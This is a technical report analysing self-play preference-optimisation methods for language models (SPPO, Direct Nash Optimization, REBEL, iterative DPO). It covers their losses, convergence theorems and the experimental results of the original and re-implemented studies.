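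Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, study the same substitution in a method used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The method replaces log Z with the average reward divided by the penalty strength. When the reward is a self-play win rate, the average is 1/2 and the loss is the same as SPPO's. They prove that the policy with the smallest loss exactly solves a modified improvement problem, which adds a χ² penalty (the average squared relative change in probability) to the usual KL penalty. The χ² term penalises large increases in probability especially heavily.

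Xu's group also compared the substitution with estimating log Z from samples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using 16 responses per mathematics problem. Training stayed stable with the average reward, but was highly unstable and could collapse with an estimated log Z. The rewards marked answers as right or wrong, so the result is about the optimiser rather than preference games. If anything, SPPO has an easier task, because its average is known in advance and Xu's group had to estimate theirs.

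With η = 1,000, SPPO probably never gets near its targets, much like REBEL's run at η = 10⁶. In the example, A would have to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to reach its target. If the policy stays far from its targets, the gradient stays close to the average of −2η[w(y) − 1/2] ∇ log π(y) throughout the round.

In that regime, 1/2 is a poor estimate of log Z/η but a good baseline. With the exact constant, the log-ratio targets for A, B and C would be 0.7, −259 and −109, so almost all of the training signal would push probabilities down. With 1/2, the targets are 100, −160 and −10, which average to zero under the current policy. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) keep the 1/2 in *RSPO*, their extension of SPPO, for a similar reason. Variance is lowest when the baseline equals the average win rate, and estimating that average from a small batch would add error.

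The 1/2 can also be derived without approximating log Z. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) starts from a game in which one player assigns rewards that separate winning responses from losing ones, with a squared penalty on large rewards. A response with win rate w appears among the winners with probability w and among the losers with probability 1 − w, so its best reward is proportional to w − 1/2. Setting β times the log-ratio equal to this reward gives the SPPO loss. The mismatch still remains, because no policy's log-ratios can equal these rewards for every response.

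Matrenok and colleagues make a fixed constant exact by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), the same formula as for a strict ranking. On a set of programming problems, their one-response regression passed 32.7% of tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. But the method cannot represent a preference cycle, because it needs a scalar reward to rank the responses.

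### Anchoring each response

SPPO's loss takes its simplest form when there is one pair per prompt and a yes-or-no label. Let a = β log(π(y_w)/πₜ(y_w)) be the scaled log-ratio of the preferred response and b the same quantity for the rejected one. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Wu and colleagues set the three losses side by side:

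| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(a − b) |
| IPO | (a − b − 1)² |
| SPPO | (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² |

DPO and IPO depend only on the gap a − b, so neither loss changes if a and b fall by the same amount and both responses become less likely. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that DPO tends to lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's. SPPO instead sets separate targets of 1/2 for the winner and −1/2 for the loser, and they consider this particularly important when each prompt has only one pair. Matrenok and colleagues make the same argument for absolute targets in general.

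A little algebra isolates what the separate targets add:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½ (a − b − 1)² + ½ (a + b)².

SPPO's loss is half of IPO's plus an anchor term that pulls the average of the two log-ratios, a and b, towards zero. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) concludes that DPO and SPPO have the same optimisation target, but its argument overlooks the anchor because it reduces SPPO to the gap between the log-ratios. A model with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has the same gap, and therefore the same DPO loss, as one with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, but the first has an SPPO loss of 2 and the second has a loss of zero.

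The anchor's practical effect depends on β. At η = 1,000, β is 0.001. If training has made both responses e³⁰ times less likely, a and b are both −0.03, and the anchor's pull back towards zero is only 6% as strong as the push to widen the gap. The loss has the property Wu and colleagues claim, but at their setting the anchor is weak unless log-ratios reach the hundreds.

### The convergence theorem

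The guarantee for SPPO, Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues, is a classical result about multiplicative weights from Freund and Schapire (1999). If the update runs for T rounds with η proportional to 1/√T, the average of the T policies, π̄, has a duality gap of order 1/√T.

The proof compares the policies with a fixed rival. In self-play each πₜ loses to itself exactly half the time, and the classical result says that no fixed rival could have done much better against the same sequence of opponents. Any rival therefore loses to π̄ with probability at least

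(1 − e^(−η))/(2η) − L/(ηT),

where L is −log of the starting policy's probability for its least likely response. The first term is close to 1/2 when η is small. The second is small when ηT is large compared with L. Shrinking η in proportion to 1/√T balances the two.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent each exact update and that training finds it. It applies to the loss with the true win rates and the true log Z, not to the version that replaces log Z with η/2. It covers the average of the policies across iterations, although in practice people use the last policy. The theorem also requires a constant-sum game, so *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant that recalibrates the judge's probabilities, includes a proof that the game stays constant-sum after its changes.

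Even if all of that holds, a useful guarantee would take far too many rounds for a language model. With 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses, L is at least 1,036. Guaranteeing that no rival wins more than 55% of the time would take roughly 400,000 rounds, with η around 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000. At those values, the first term alone would guarantee only that a rival loses at least 0.05% of the time, and the second term removes even that guarantee. The theorem is a reason to approximate the update, but it is not evidence of how good their trained models are.

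### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using a third of them in each round. They used none of the dataset's responses. Instead, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared these in pairs, and training used only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. PairRM's preferences need not be transitive, so the game they define may not reduce to maximising a reward.

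The Self-Play Preference Optimization paper also reports results for iterative DPO and iterative IPO in the same set-up. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. Before this training, the model scored 17.1%, and its responses averaged 1,676 characters.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 |
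| Iterative IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |

The paper's text gives a higher best score for IPO (25.45%) than its table does. After one round, the three methods are within about a point of each other, which is less than the sampling error on a benchmark of 805 prompts. SPPO's advantage comes from the later rounds, when it kept improving while the other two declined. Starting from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 31.7%, then 35.2% and 38.8%, but there was no DPO or IPO run on that model for comparison.

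The strongest rival was a version of the same Mistral model that Snorkel had already released, trained with three rounds of iterative DPO and also using PairRM as the judge. It scored 26.4%, about four points above the DPO run by Wu and colleagues and two points below SPPO. The gap between the two DPO implementations was therefore larger than the gap between SPPO and the better one. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge, Snorkel's model and SPPO practically tied at 7.58 and 7.59 out of 10. SPPO led by more on Arena-Hard, with 23.3 against 20.7.

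On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, SPPO's average rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds, then fell to 66.4 after the third. DPO and IPO ended below the starting model, at 64.5 and 64.7. The Llama model improved in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3.

When PairRM judged the trained models against each other, however, SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds but lost to it in the third. PairRM's preferences are the payoffs of the game that both methods were playing, so IPO ended up better at that game even though it did worse with an outside judge. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses, and IPO's average response length of 2,760 characters is consistent with that.

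It is also hard to tell whether SPPO's gains over DPO and IPO come from its loss or from its training data. DPO and IPO used yes-or-no labels, whereas SPPO used estimated win rates, which also indicate how strong each preference is. A comparison with REBEL's loss on the same win rates would have separated the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

The main ablation varied how many responses went into each win-rate estimate. Using only the best and worst responses gave length-controlled win rates of 23.9%, 26.9% and 28.3% over the three rounds, almost the same as using all five. The raw win rate in the last round was 28.2% instead of 31.0%, and the responses were about 200 characters shorter. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO tolerates noisy win rates. They report no experiment that varies the constant.

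## Direct Nash Optimization: from soft labels to the DPO loss

Self-Play Preference Optimization fits each response separately, using an inexact constant in place of log Z. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses pairs, so log Z cancels as it does in REBEL, but it replaces REBEL's squared error with DPO's logistic loss. Rosset and colleagues present two versions of DNO. The theoretical version gives every pair a soft label and comes with guarantees. The practical version, which they used in their experiments, treats one response in each pair as the certain winner, which reduces the loss to DPO's.

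### Cross-entropy on win-rate differences

In the theoretical algorithm, the reward of a response is its win rate w(y) against the current policy. Any candidate policy π also has an implicit reward, which comes from solving the exact update for w(y):

implicit reward of y = β log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) + β log Z.

(The original paper prints Z where log Z belongs. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, restate the formula with the logarithm.) If π is the exact next policy, its implicit reward equals the win rate for every response, so training tries to bring the two into line. For a pair y and y′, let

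Δ = β [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y′)/πₜ(y′))]

be the difference in implicit reward, from which log Z has dropped out. The loss is the cross-entropy between the sigmoids of the true difference and the implicit one:

−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(Δ)), where z = σ(w(y) − w(y′)).

The soft label z is the sigmoid of the difference between the win rates of y and y′, so it can differ from the probability that y beats y′. In the A, B, C example, A beats B 90% of the time, but their win rates differ by only 0.26, so the label for A against B is σ(0.26) ≈ 0.565.

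For a given z, cross-entropy is lowest when σ(Δ) = z, which means Δ = w(y) − w(y′). REBEL fits this equation by least squares, so a perfect fit again gives the exact update. Near the target, DNO's loss rises above its minimum by roughly a tenth to an eighth of the squared error, so it behaves like a scaled-down version of REBEL's loss. Far from the target, its slope in Δ never exceeds 1, while the slope of a squared loss keeps growing. A few badly fitted pairs therefore influence training less than they would under REBEL.

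The correct Δ for a pair does not depend on where the pair came from, so the two responses can come from any source, including a stronger model. Rosset and colleagues sample mainly from the current policy, in a scheme they call batched on-policy. The model generates a large batch of responses and trains on the whole batch before generating new ones.

In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues extend the same loss to the regularised game by replacing πₜ in the log-ratios with Nash-MD's blend of the current and reference policies. Both responses share the blend's normalising constant, so it cancels too. The method converges on average if win rates are measured against the current policy. For the last policy to converge, they must be measured against the blend, which is hard to sample from.

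### Why an exact step beats the current policy

The exact update maximises P(π ≻ πₜ) − β KL(π‖πₜ). The current policy is itself one of the candidates, and it scores exactly 1/2, because it beats itself half the time and pays no penalty. The maximiser cannot score less, so

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ).

Therefore, whenever an exact step changes the policy, the new policy wins more than half of its comparisons with the old one, and the size of the change gives a lower bound on the improvement.

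The bound can be turned into an equality. Averaging the log-ratio equation for the exact update over the new policy gives β KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) = P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) − β log Z. By the identity that gave the error in SPPO's constant, β log Z = 1/2 + β KL(πₜ‖πₜ₊₁), so

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) = 1/2 + β KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) + β KL(πₜ‖πₜ₊₁).

The two divergences are nearly equal for small steps, so the actual gain is about twice the guaranteed one. In the example with β = 1, the bound guarantees a win rate of 50.6%, and the new policy achieves 51.2%.

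Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but the inequality shows only that each policy beats the one just before it. With cyclic preferences, the policies can do this and still return to where they started. In the example, a model that switched from always answering B to always answering A, then C, then B again would improve on its predecessor at every step. Their convergence guarantee is for the average of the policies. Tsai and colleagues add that the inequality does not imply that benchmark scores rise at every iteration or that the model overtakes a fixed teacher.

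It also holds only for the exact next policy, while training produces an approximation. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the fitted policy's win rate can fall below the exact policy's by at most the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The exact step in the example gains 1.2 percentage points, so any fit within a distance of 0.012 still beats the old policy. A smaller intended step requires a more accurate fit.

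### Theorem 1 and where to sample

How close the fit gets is the subject of DNO's main theorem. Suppose one iteration trains on N pairs, with one response in each pair from a policy μ₁ and the other from μ₂. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update, averaged over prompts, is at most a constant times

C R² log(|Π|/δ) / N.

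Π is the set of policies the model can represent. The squared distance falls as 1/N, so halving the distance itself takes four times as many pairs.

The theorem assumes realisability and boundedness. Realisability means that Π contains the exact update of any policy that training might reach. Boundedness means that every log-ratio between a candidate policy and the current policy lies between −R and R. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that bounding log-probabilities is unconventional, but point out that practitioners can measure and control these log-ratios during training.

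C is the concentrability coefficient, a ratio of two averages of the same squared error. The error is how far the learned policy's log-ratio difference for a pair of responses is from the exact value. The numerator averages the squared error over pairs with one response from the exact next policy and one from the learned policy, and the denominator averages it over the training pairs. C is large when training fits well on the responses it sampled but badly on responses the next policy would give.

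The proof has the following steps:

1. A standard result on cross-entropy regression shows that the sigmoids of Δ and of the true difference are close on the training distribution.
2. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs, where a small error in its value can hide a large error in Δ. Boundedness limits how large, and this is where R² comes from.
3. Multiplying by C carries the result over from the training pairs to the policies being compared.
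4. If two policies have nearly the same log-ratios on their own responses, their total variation distance is small.

C would be smallest if both responses came from the exact next policy, which is not yet available. One could imitate that policy by rejection sampling, drawing from the current policy and discarding most of the low-scoring responses. But Rosset and colleagues estimate that this would reduce sample efficiency about as much as the larger C that comes from using the current policy directly. The current policy's responses can also serve as the opponents that define w(y). Drawing both responses from the same policy differs from the advice for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, where in theory it is better to draw them from two distinct distributions.

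A short calculation supports the choice when the step size η is small. The exact update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η w(y))/Z. The numerator is at most e^η and Z is at least e^(η/2), so no response becomes more than e^(η/2) times as likely. If the learned policy stays within the same limit, C is at most e^η when both responses come from the current policy. This limit is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. REBEL's coverage requirement is much harder to meet because it applies to an arbitrary policy, while DNO's applies only to the next one.

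The theorem is still of little use as a numerical guarantee. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about e^(8 × 10¹⁰) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 8 × 10¹⁰ if Π includes them all. The largest possible distance is 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes tens of billions of pairs unless the unstated constant is tiny. The theorem also covers only a single iteration, and Rosset and colleagues say only that they expect the errors to add to those in Swamy's convergence result. It assumes the soft labels are exact, although each depends on two win rates that must be estimated. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the practical algorithm does not inherit the guarantees.

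### From a soft label to a certain win

Estimating the win rates is the reason that Rosset and colleagues give for changing the loss. A handful of sampled opponents gives a rough ranking of the responses but not an accurate value of σ(w(y) − w(y′)). Their practical version therefore ranks the sampled responses, keeps pairs that are far apart in the ranking, and sets the label of the higher-ranked response to 1. The second term of the cross-entropy vanishes, which leaves

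−log σ( β̃ log(π(y_w)/πₜ(y_w)) − β̃ log(π(y_l)/πₜ(y_l)) ).

This is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. The coefficient is written β̃ because it is no longer simply 1/η.

The practical loss uses a label of 1, which is well above any soft label possible in the theory. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and the soft label is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, reached when a response that always wins is paired with one that always loses. For A against B, the practical loss replaces 0.565 with 1. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, this makes the push towards A nearly eight times as strong (0.5 against 0.065).

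Rosset and colleagues deal with the ceiling by multiplying both the win rates and β by a constant c. The exact update stays the same because it depends only on w(y)/β, but the soft label becomes σ(c [w(y) − w(y′)]), which approaches 1 as c grows. The coefficient in the loss becomes β̃ = cβ.

The smaller the gap between the two win rates, the larger c must be. For a soft label of 0.95, c times the gap must be about 2.94, so c ≈ 3.7 for a gap of 0.8 and c ≈ 11.3 for the gap of 0.26 between A and B. A large c pushes the labels onto the flat part of the sigmoid, where errors in Δ are hard to detect. Rosset and colleagues say that this worsens the bound in Theorem 1 but do not say by how much. If c is put into step 2 of the proof, the bound on the squared distance appears to grow in proportion to (1 + e^c)². Compared with c = 1, it is about 120 times as large at c = 3.7 and 500 million times as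 large at c = 11.3. This is the reason for using large-margin pairs, which allow a label near 1 without a very large c.

Labels of 0.95 and 1 produce similar gradients at first, but the loss is lowest at Δ ≈ 2.94 with a label of 0.95, whereas it keeps falling as Δ grows with a label of 1. The hard label also discards the size of the gap, so pairs with gaps of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same loss at the same Δ.

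The coefficient β̃ is also a problem. Rosset and colleagues expect it to be relatively large because of the rescaling argument, but their experiments used 0.1 or 0.05, which are ordinary values for DPO. Reaching a label of 0.95 requires c ≥ 2.94 even with the largest possible gap, so β̃ = 0.1 implies an η of at least 29. In the example, an exact step of that size would move 98% of the probability to A. On this reading, the practical algorithm's target is close to the best reply to the current policy, far from the gradual update that the convergence theory relies on.

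Nobody seems to have tested the rescaling argument directly. Tsai and colleagues, who re-implemented the practical algorithm, say they did not run the right experiment, which would vary β̃ at a fixed margin. They found that changing the minimum margin made little difference. They also point out that their margin, like Rosset and colleagues', is a gap between scores on a judge's rating scale, and nobody has checked how such a gap relates to a gap in win rates.

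### Is it only iterative DPO?

The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization is, in form, an iterative DPO. Rosset and colleagues say so and call the resemblance deliberate, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as an online version of DPO. Tsai and colleagues say the difference is in how the pairs are built. The more interesting claim in the original paper is that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function. DPO's derivation assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so it is not obvious why this should work when preferences form a cycle.

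There is a reason, but it is not the rescaling argument. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent samples from πₜ and the label is a single verdict from the judge, so that y wins with probability P(y ≻ y′). Let s(y) = β log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) be the score that the trained policy gives to y. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives the gradient of the average DPO loss for any preference function, transitive or not. With the current policy as both the sampler and the reference, the gradient is zero when, for every response y,

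Σ πₜ(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = w(y).

The left side is the win rate against the current policy that the scores predict for y, and the right side is y's true win rate against that policy. DPO therefore needs to get only each response's *average* win rate right. Getting every pair right would be impossible when preferences form a cycle. The consequences below are derived in this report, except where a source is named.

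With the example's policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), solving the three equations puts A's score 1.13 above B's and 0.47 above C's. The table compares the fitted probabilities with the true ones.

| | True value | Fitted by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| B beats C | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| C beats A | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Win rate of A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Win rate of B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Win rate of C | 0.49 | 0.49 |

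The fit reverses the preference in two of the three pairs, but all three win rates are correct, and the multiplicative-weights update uses only the win rates.

A higher win rate gives a higher score, because the left side of the equation increases with s(y). This is a known property of the Bradley-Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting the model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the proof, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) restates the result for reward-based RLHF. In those papers the ranking is a limitation because it is fixed once and the policy then maximises it. Iterative DPO instead recomputes it each round against a new opponent.

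The scores are also close to the right size. For small z, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, and the equation becomes

log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) ≈ 4 (w(y) − 1/2)/β + a constant shared by all responses.

This is the multiplicative-weights update with step size η = 4/β. The formula's accuracy depends on how far the win rates are from one half, not on β. In the example, it gives score differences of 1.04 and 0.44, compared with 1.13 and 0.47 for the exact solution. With β = 1, DPO moves the policy to about (0.69, 0.13, 0.17), and the exact update with η = 4 moves it to (0.68, 0.14, 0.18). At the common setting β = 0.1, the equivalent η is 40, so a fully trained round of iterative DPO would again be a very large step.

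Among policies that give every response some probability, the ones iterative DPO leaves unchanged are exactly the Nash policies, which no rival can beat. If all the scores are equal, every predicted win rate is 1/2, and so is every true win rate. Conversely, if every response wins half the time, equal scores solve the equation. This does not show that repeated rounds converge to a Nash policy, and with large steps they may well cycle.

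This result requires resetting the reference to the current policy in each round. The online DPO that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024 keeps a fixed reference, as Tsai and colleagues note, so the natural comparison is with the regularised game. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that in a game with two responses, the regularised Nash policy is a stationary point of online DPO only if each response beats the other half the time. The proof uses the same penalty strength for both, β = τ. Most of the mismatch comes from the factor of four in the approximation above. With β = 4τ, the condition for agreement becomes σ(4(p − 1/2)) = p, where p is the probability that one response beats the other. This nearly holds at p = 0.6, where the left side is 0.599, but at p = 0.9 the left side is 0.83.

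### Labels that always point the same way

The argument works because the labels are random. If A beats B in 90% of judgements, one training pair in ten has B as the winner, and these contrary pairs keep the gap between the scores of A and B from growing indefinitely. The practical version of DNO ranks the responses first and always labels the higher-ranked one as the winner, so a given ranking never produces a contrary pair.

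Without contrary pairs, the DPO loss has no finite optimum. In the example, ranking by true win rate puts A first, C second and B last. Every pair then follows that order, including the one that ranks A above C, even though the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time. The loss falls towards zero as A's probability approaches 1, whatever the value of β. Rosset and colleagues cite a warning from Azar and colleagues about this overfitting to deterministic preferences. A deterministic judge causes the same problem if its preferences are transitive, but if they form a cycle, every response loses to another and the optimum stays finite.

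The result of training then depends on when it stops. At the first gradient step all the scores are zero, so, as Tsai and colleagues observe, every pair has the same weight, however large the gap between its ratings. With random labels on independent pairs, the average first step pushes each response up or down in proportion to w(y) − 1/2, as in SPPO. Ranked labels replace the win rate w(y) with the response's rank, the share of the current policy's responses that it outranks, with ties counting half. For A, B and C these shares are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.40, compared with win rates of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.49. The first step still improves the policy against its previous version, because rank rises with win rate, but it exaggerates A's lead and pushes C down much harder.

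Ranked labels exaggerate differences in win rate more as the policy nears equilibrium. If the win rates are 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, random labels are nearly balanced and the policy hardly changes. Ranked labels still always favor the response with the higher win rate, so training would keep making full-sized updates based on tiny differences. The margin filter can prevent this, though that isn't part of its official justification. If the win rates are accurate, requiring a minimum gap removes all the pairs once every response wins about half the time, and training stops. A filter based on a judge's ratings would not necessarily stop training there, because two responses can differ by several points while winning equally often against the current policy.

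## How the practical Direct Nash Optimization pipeline builds its training pairs

The practical version of DNO uses the ordinary DPO loss, so anything distinctive about it must come from how it collects and filters its pairs. Rosset and colleagues also include a response from a stronger model for every prompt, a competitor that the self-play game does not have.

### One iteration

GPT-4-Turbo had two jobs in the original experiments. As the teacher, it wrote one response to every prompt, and as the annotator, it scored all the candidates, its own included. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. Rosset and colleagues split its 60,000 prompts into three parts, so that each iteration had new ones. An iteration has five steps:

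1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy, known as the student, and add the teacher's response.
2. Show all six to the annotator in a single query. It scores each one on a rubric worth up to six points. The first points are for a relevant answer, the fifth requires the answer to be entirely correct, and the sixth requires it to be concise and expert as well.
3. Form pairs. The winner must score at least 5 and the loser at least two points less. If the winner is a student response, a one-point gap is enough, because the teacher's responses rarely score below 5.
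4. Add old pairs: up to 30% of those from the previous iteration and 15% of those from the one before. This replay is meant to stop the model from slipping back into behaviour that earlier rounds penalised.
5. Train on the pairs for one epoch with the DPO loss, with the reference reset to the current policy.

Suppose the student's responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's scores 5. The student's best response beats all five others. Its second-best beats the student's three lower-scoring responses. The teacher's response, which needs the wider margin, beats only the student's last two. That makes ten pairs, in which the teacher's response wins twice and loses once.

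The algorithm as stated ranks the candidates by their win rates in pairwise comparisons, which would take 15 comparisons for six responses, whereas the rubric needs one query. In theory, the margin helps by bringing the soft labels closer to 1. Rosset and colleagues also tested it in a run of offline DPO (on a fixed dataset). When they dropped the third of UltraFeedback's pairs with the smallest rating gaps, the win rate rose from 9.6% to 11.6%, a gain not much larger than the sampling error.

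### The original results

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Rosset and colleagues compared three iterations of DNO with several controls on the same prompts. One control, SPIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024), skips the annotator and always labels the teacher's response as the winner. In the example above, SPIN would form five pairs, including one in which the teacher's response, scored 5, is labeled the winner over a student response scored 6. DNO-Restrictive uses the annotator but keeps only the pairs that the teacher wins (two in the example). DNO-Lookahead shuffles all the pairs from three iterations of DNO and trains the starting model on them in a single pass.

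The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, average response lengths in characters, and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 11.62 | 7.96 | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
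| SPIN | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61 | 19.21 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Lookahead | 18.58 | 18.28 | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that training must let the student's responses win against the teacher's. As evidence, they compare DNO with DNO-Restrictive. DNO leads by 5.8 points on the raw win rate but only 1.0 after the length adjustment, so much of its advantage may come from its longer responses. The remaining gap is also smaller than the sampling error of a single score, which is about 1.4 points for a score near 20% on 805 prompts. The evidence for DNO over SPIN is stronger, with a gap of 6.4 points after the adjustment.

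DNO-Lookahead is the most useful control for testing the effect of the game itself, because it trains on the same pairs as DNO but not in successive rounds. It scored four points lower than DNO on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but had the highest MT-Bench score in the table. Rosset and colleagues put more trust in AlpacaEval, which has ten times as many prompts as MT-Bench.

The mix of pairs changed quickly. In the first iteration, the teacher beat the student in 30,700 new pairs and lost in 4,200. By the third, the teacher won 7,100 and lost 32,400, and the student's wins over the teacher made up 64% of all new pairs. The pairing rule favours student wins, since five student responses are compared with one teacher response and need a smaller lead to win.

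The student's responses to the training prompts also became much longer, averaging 162 words at the start, 671 after one iteration and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues say the spike wasted computation on a spurious signal, and they wish they had been better equipped to control it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2% over the three iterations, although the average over six standard tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

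A larger run used ten times as many prompts, about 600,000, split over six iterations. Its length-controlled win rates were 9.0%, 14.6%, 21.8%, 22.9%, 32.1% and 33.05%, the last a state-of-the-art score for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024. The paper's headline gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, compares the initial raw win rate with the final length-controlled one. Using length-controlled rates for both, the gain is 22.3 points. The MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 6.88 to 6.97.

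After three iterations, the larger run had used five times as many prompts as the smaller one and scored slightly lower (21.8% against 22.6%). Its eventual advantage came from the extra iterations. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of iterations matters more than the amount of data in each, though they did not test this thoroughly. Each iteration cost about $34,000 for GPT-4 to annotate the responses and $6,000 to sample them, or roughly $240,000 over six iterations, excluding training and the teacher's responses.

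### An independent re-implementation

All of these results came from one base model and one proprietary annotator. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline from its published description and ran it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Their study appeared in 2026, but they ran every experiment between late July and December 2024, using models and a judge from that period.

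They kept five samples per prompt, the six-point rubric, three iterations and the same replay fractions, with β = 0.1. But they accepted a one-point gap only when a student response beat the teacher's, so pairs of student responses needed a two-point gap. In the example above, this leaves eight pairs instead of ten. They also switched to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

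In the main runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, and both the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0. In other runs, a larger open-weight model from the student's family replaced GPT-4o as annotator. The table shows length-controlled percentage win rates against GPT-4o, which are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

| Student and annotator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length at start | Length after round 3 |
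|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GPT-4o | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 2,237 | 3,786 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 2,237 | 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 1,375 | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large 2 | 6.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 1,375 | 7,699 |

With GPT-4o as annotator, both models improved in every round. The Llama student also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4% under the same protocol, although the two never competed directly. With open-weight annotators, the gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, the Llama gain was only 45% as large, while the Mistral run matched the one with GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues conclude that an open model can do the rating, but they do not claim that the whole pipeline can run without a proprietary model, because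 they did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs.

The Mistral gains are hard to interpret because the model's responses grew more than fivefold. This is far outside the usual range of the length adjustment, and Tsai and colleagues did not check that the adjustment still works there.

Their baselines for Llama were offline DPO, at 37.0%, and supervised fine-tuning, at 33.7%. The fine-tuning baseline was weak because its targets were UltraFeedback responses from 2023 models. They also ran SPPO and online DPO but tuned only the learning rate, and both methods scored below the starting model. They draw no conclusions about either method. Across the experiments, switching between two learning rates changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

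Starting from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint made little difference for Llama, which reached 44.9%, but Mistral reached only 12.6%.

A three-iteration run used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write the teacher's responses and half for rating. It took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### Removing parts of the pipeline

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time, using Llama with GPT-4o as annotator. They used a separate configuration, in which the full method scored 43.9% instead of 45.3%. The table shows win rates against GPT-4o after three iterations.

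| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always wins (SPIN rule) | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| Full method, fine-tuned start | 44.9 | 45.1 | 4,342 |
| No replay, fine-tuned start | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

Removing the teacher's responses lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 6.9 points but the raw win rate by only 0.9. The length adjustment raised the score of the full method, which has the longest responses in the table, by 2.1 points and lowered the score of the variant without teacher responses by 3.9. The ranking of the two pair rules also depends on the adjustment, since the SPIN rule did as well as the full method on the raw win rate.

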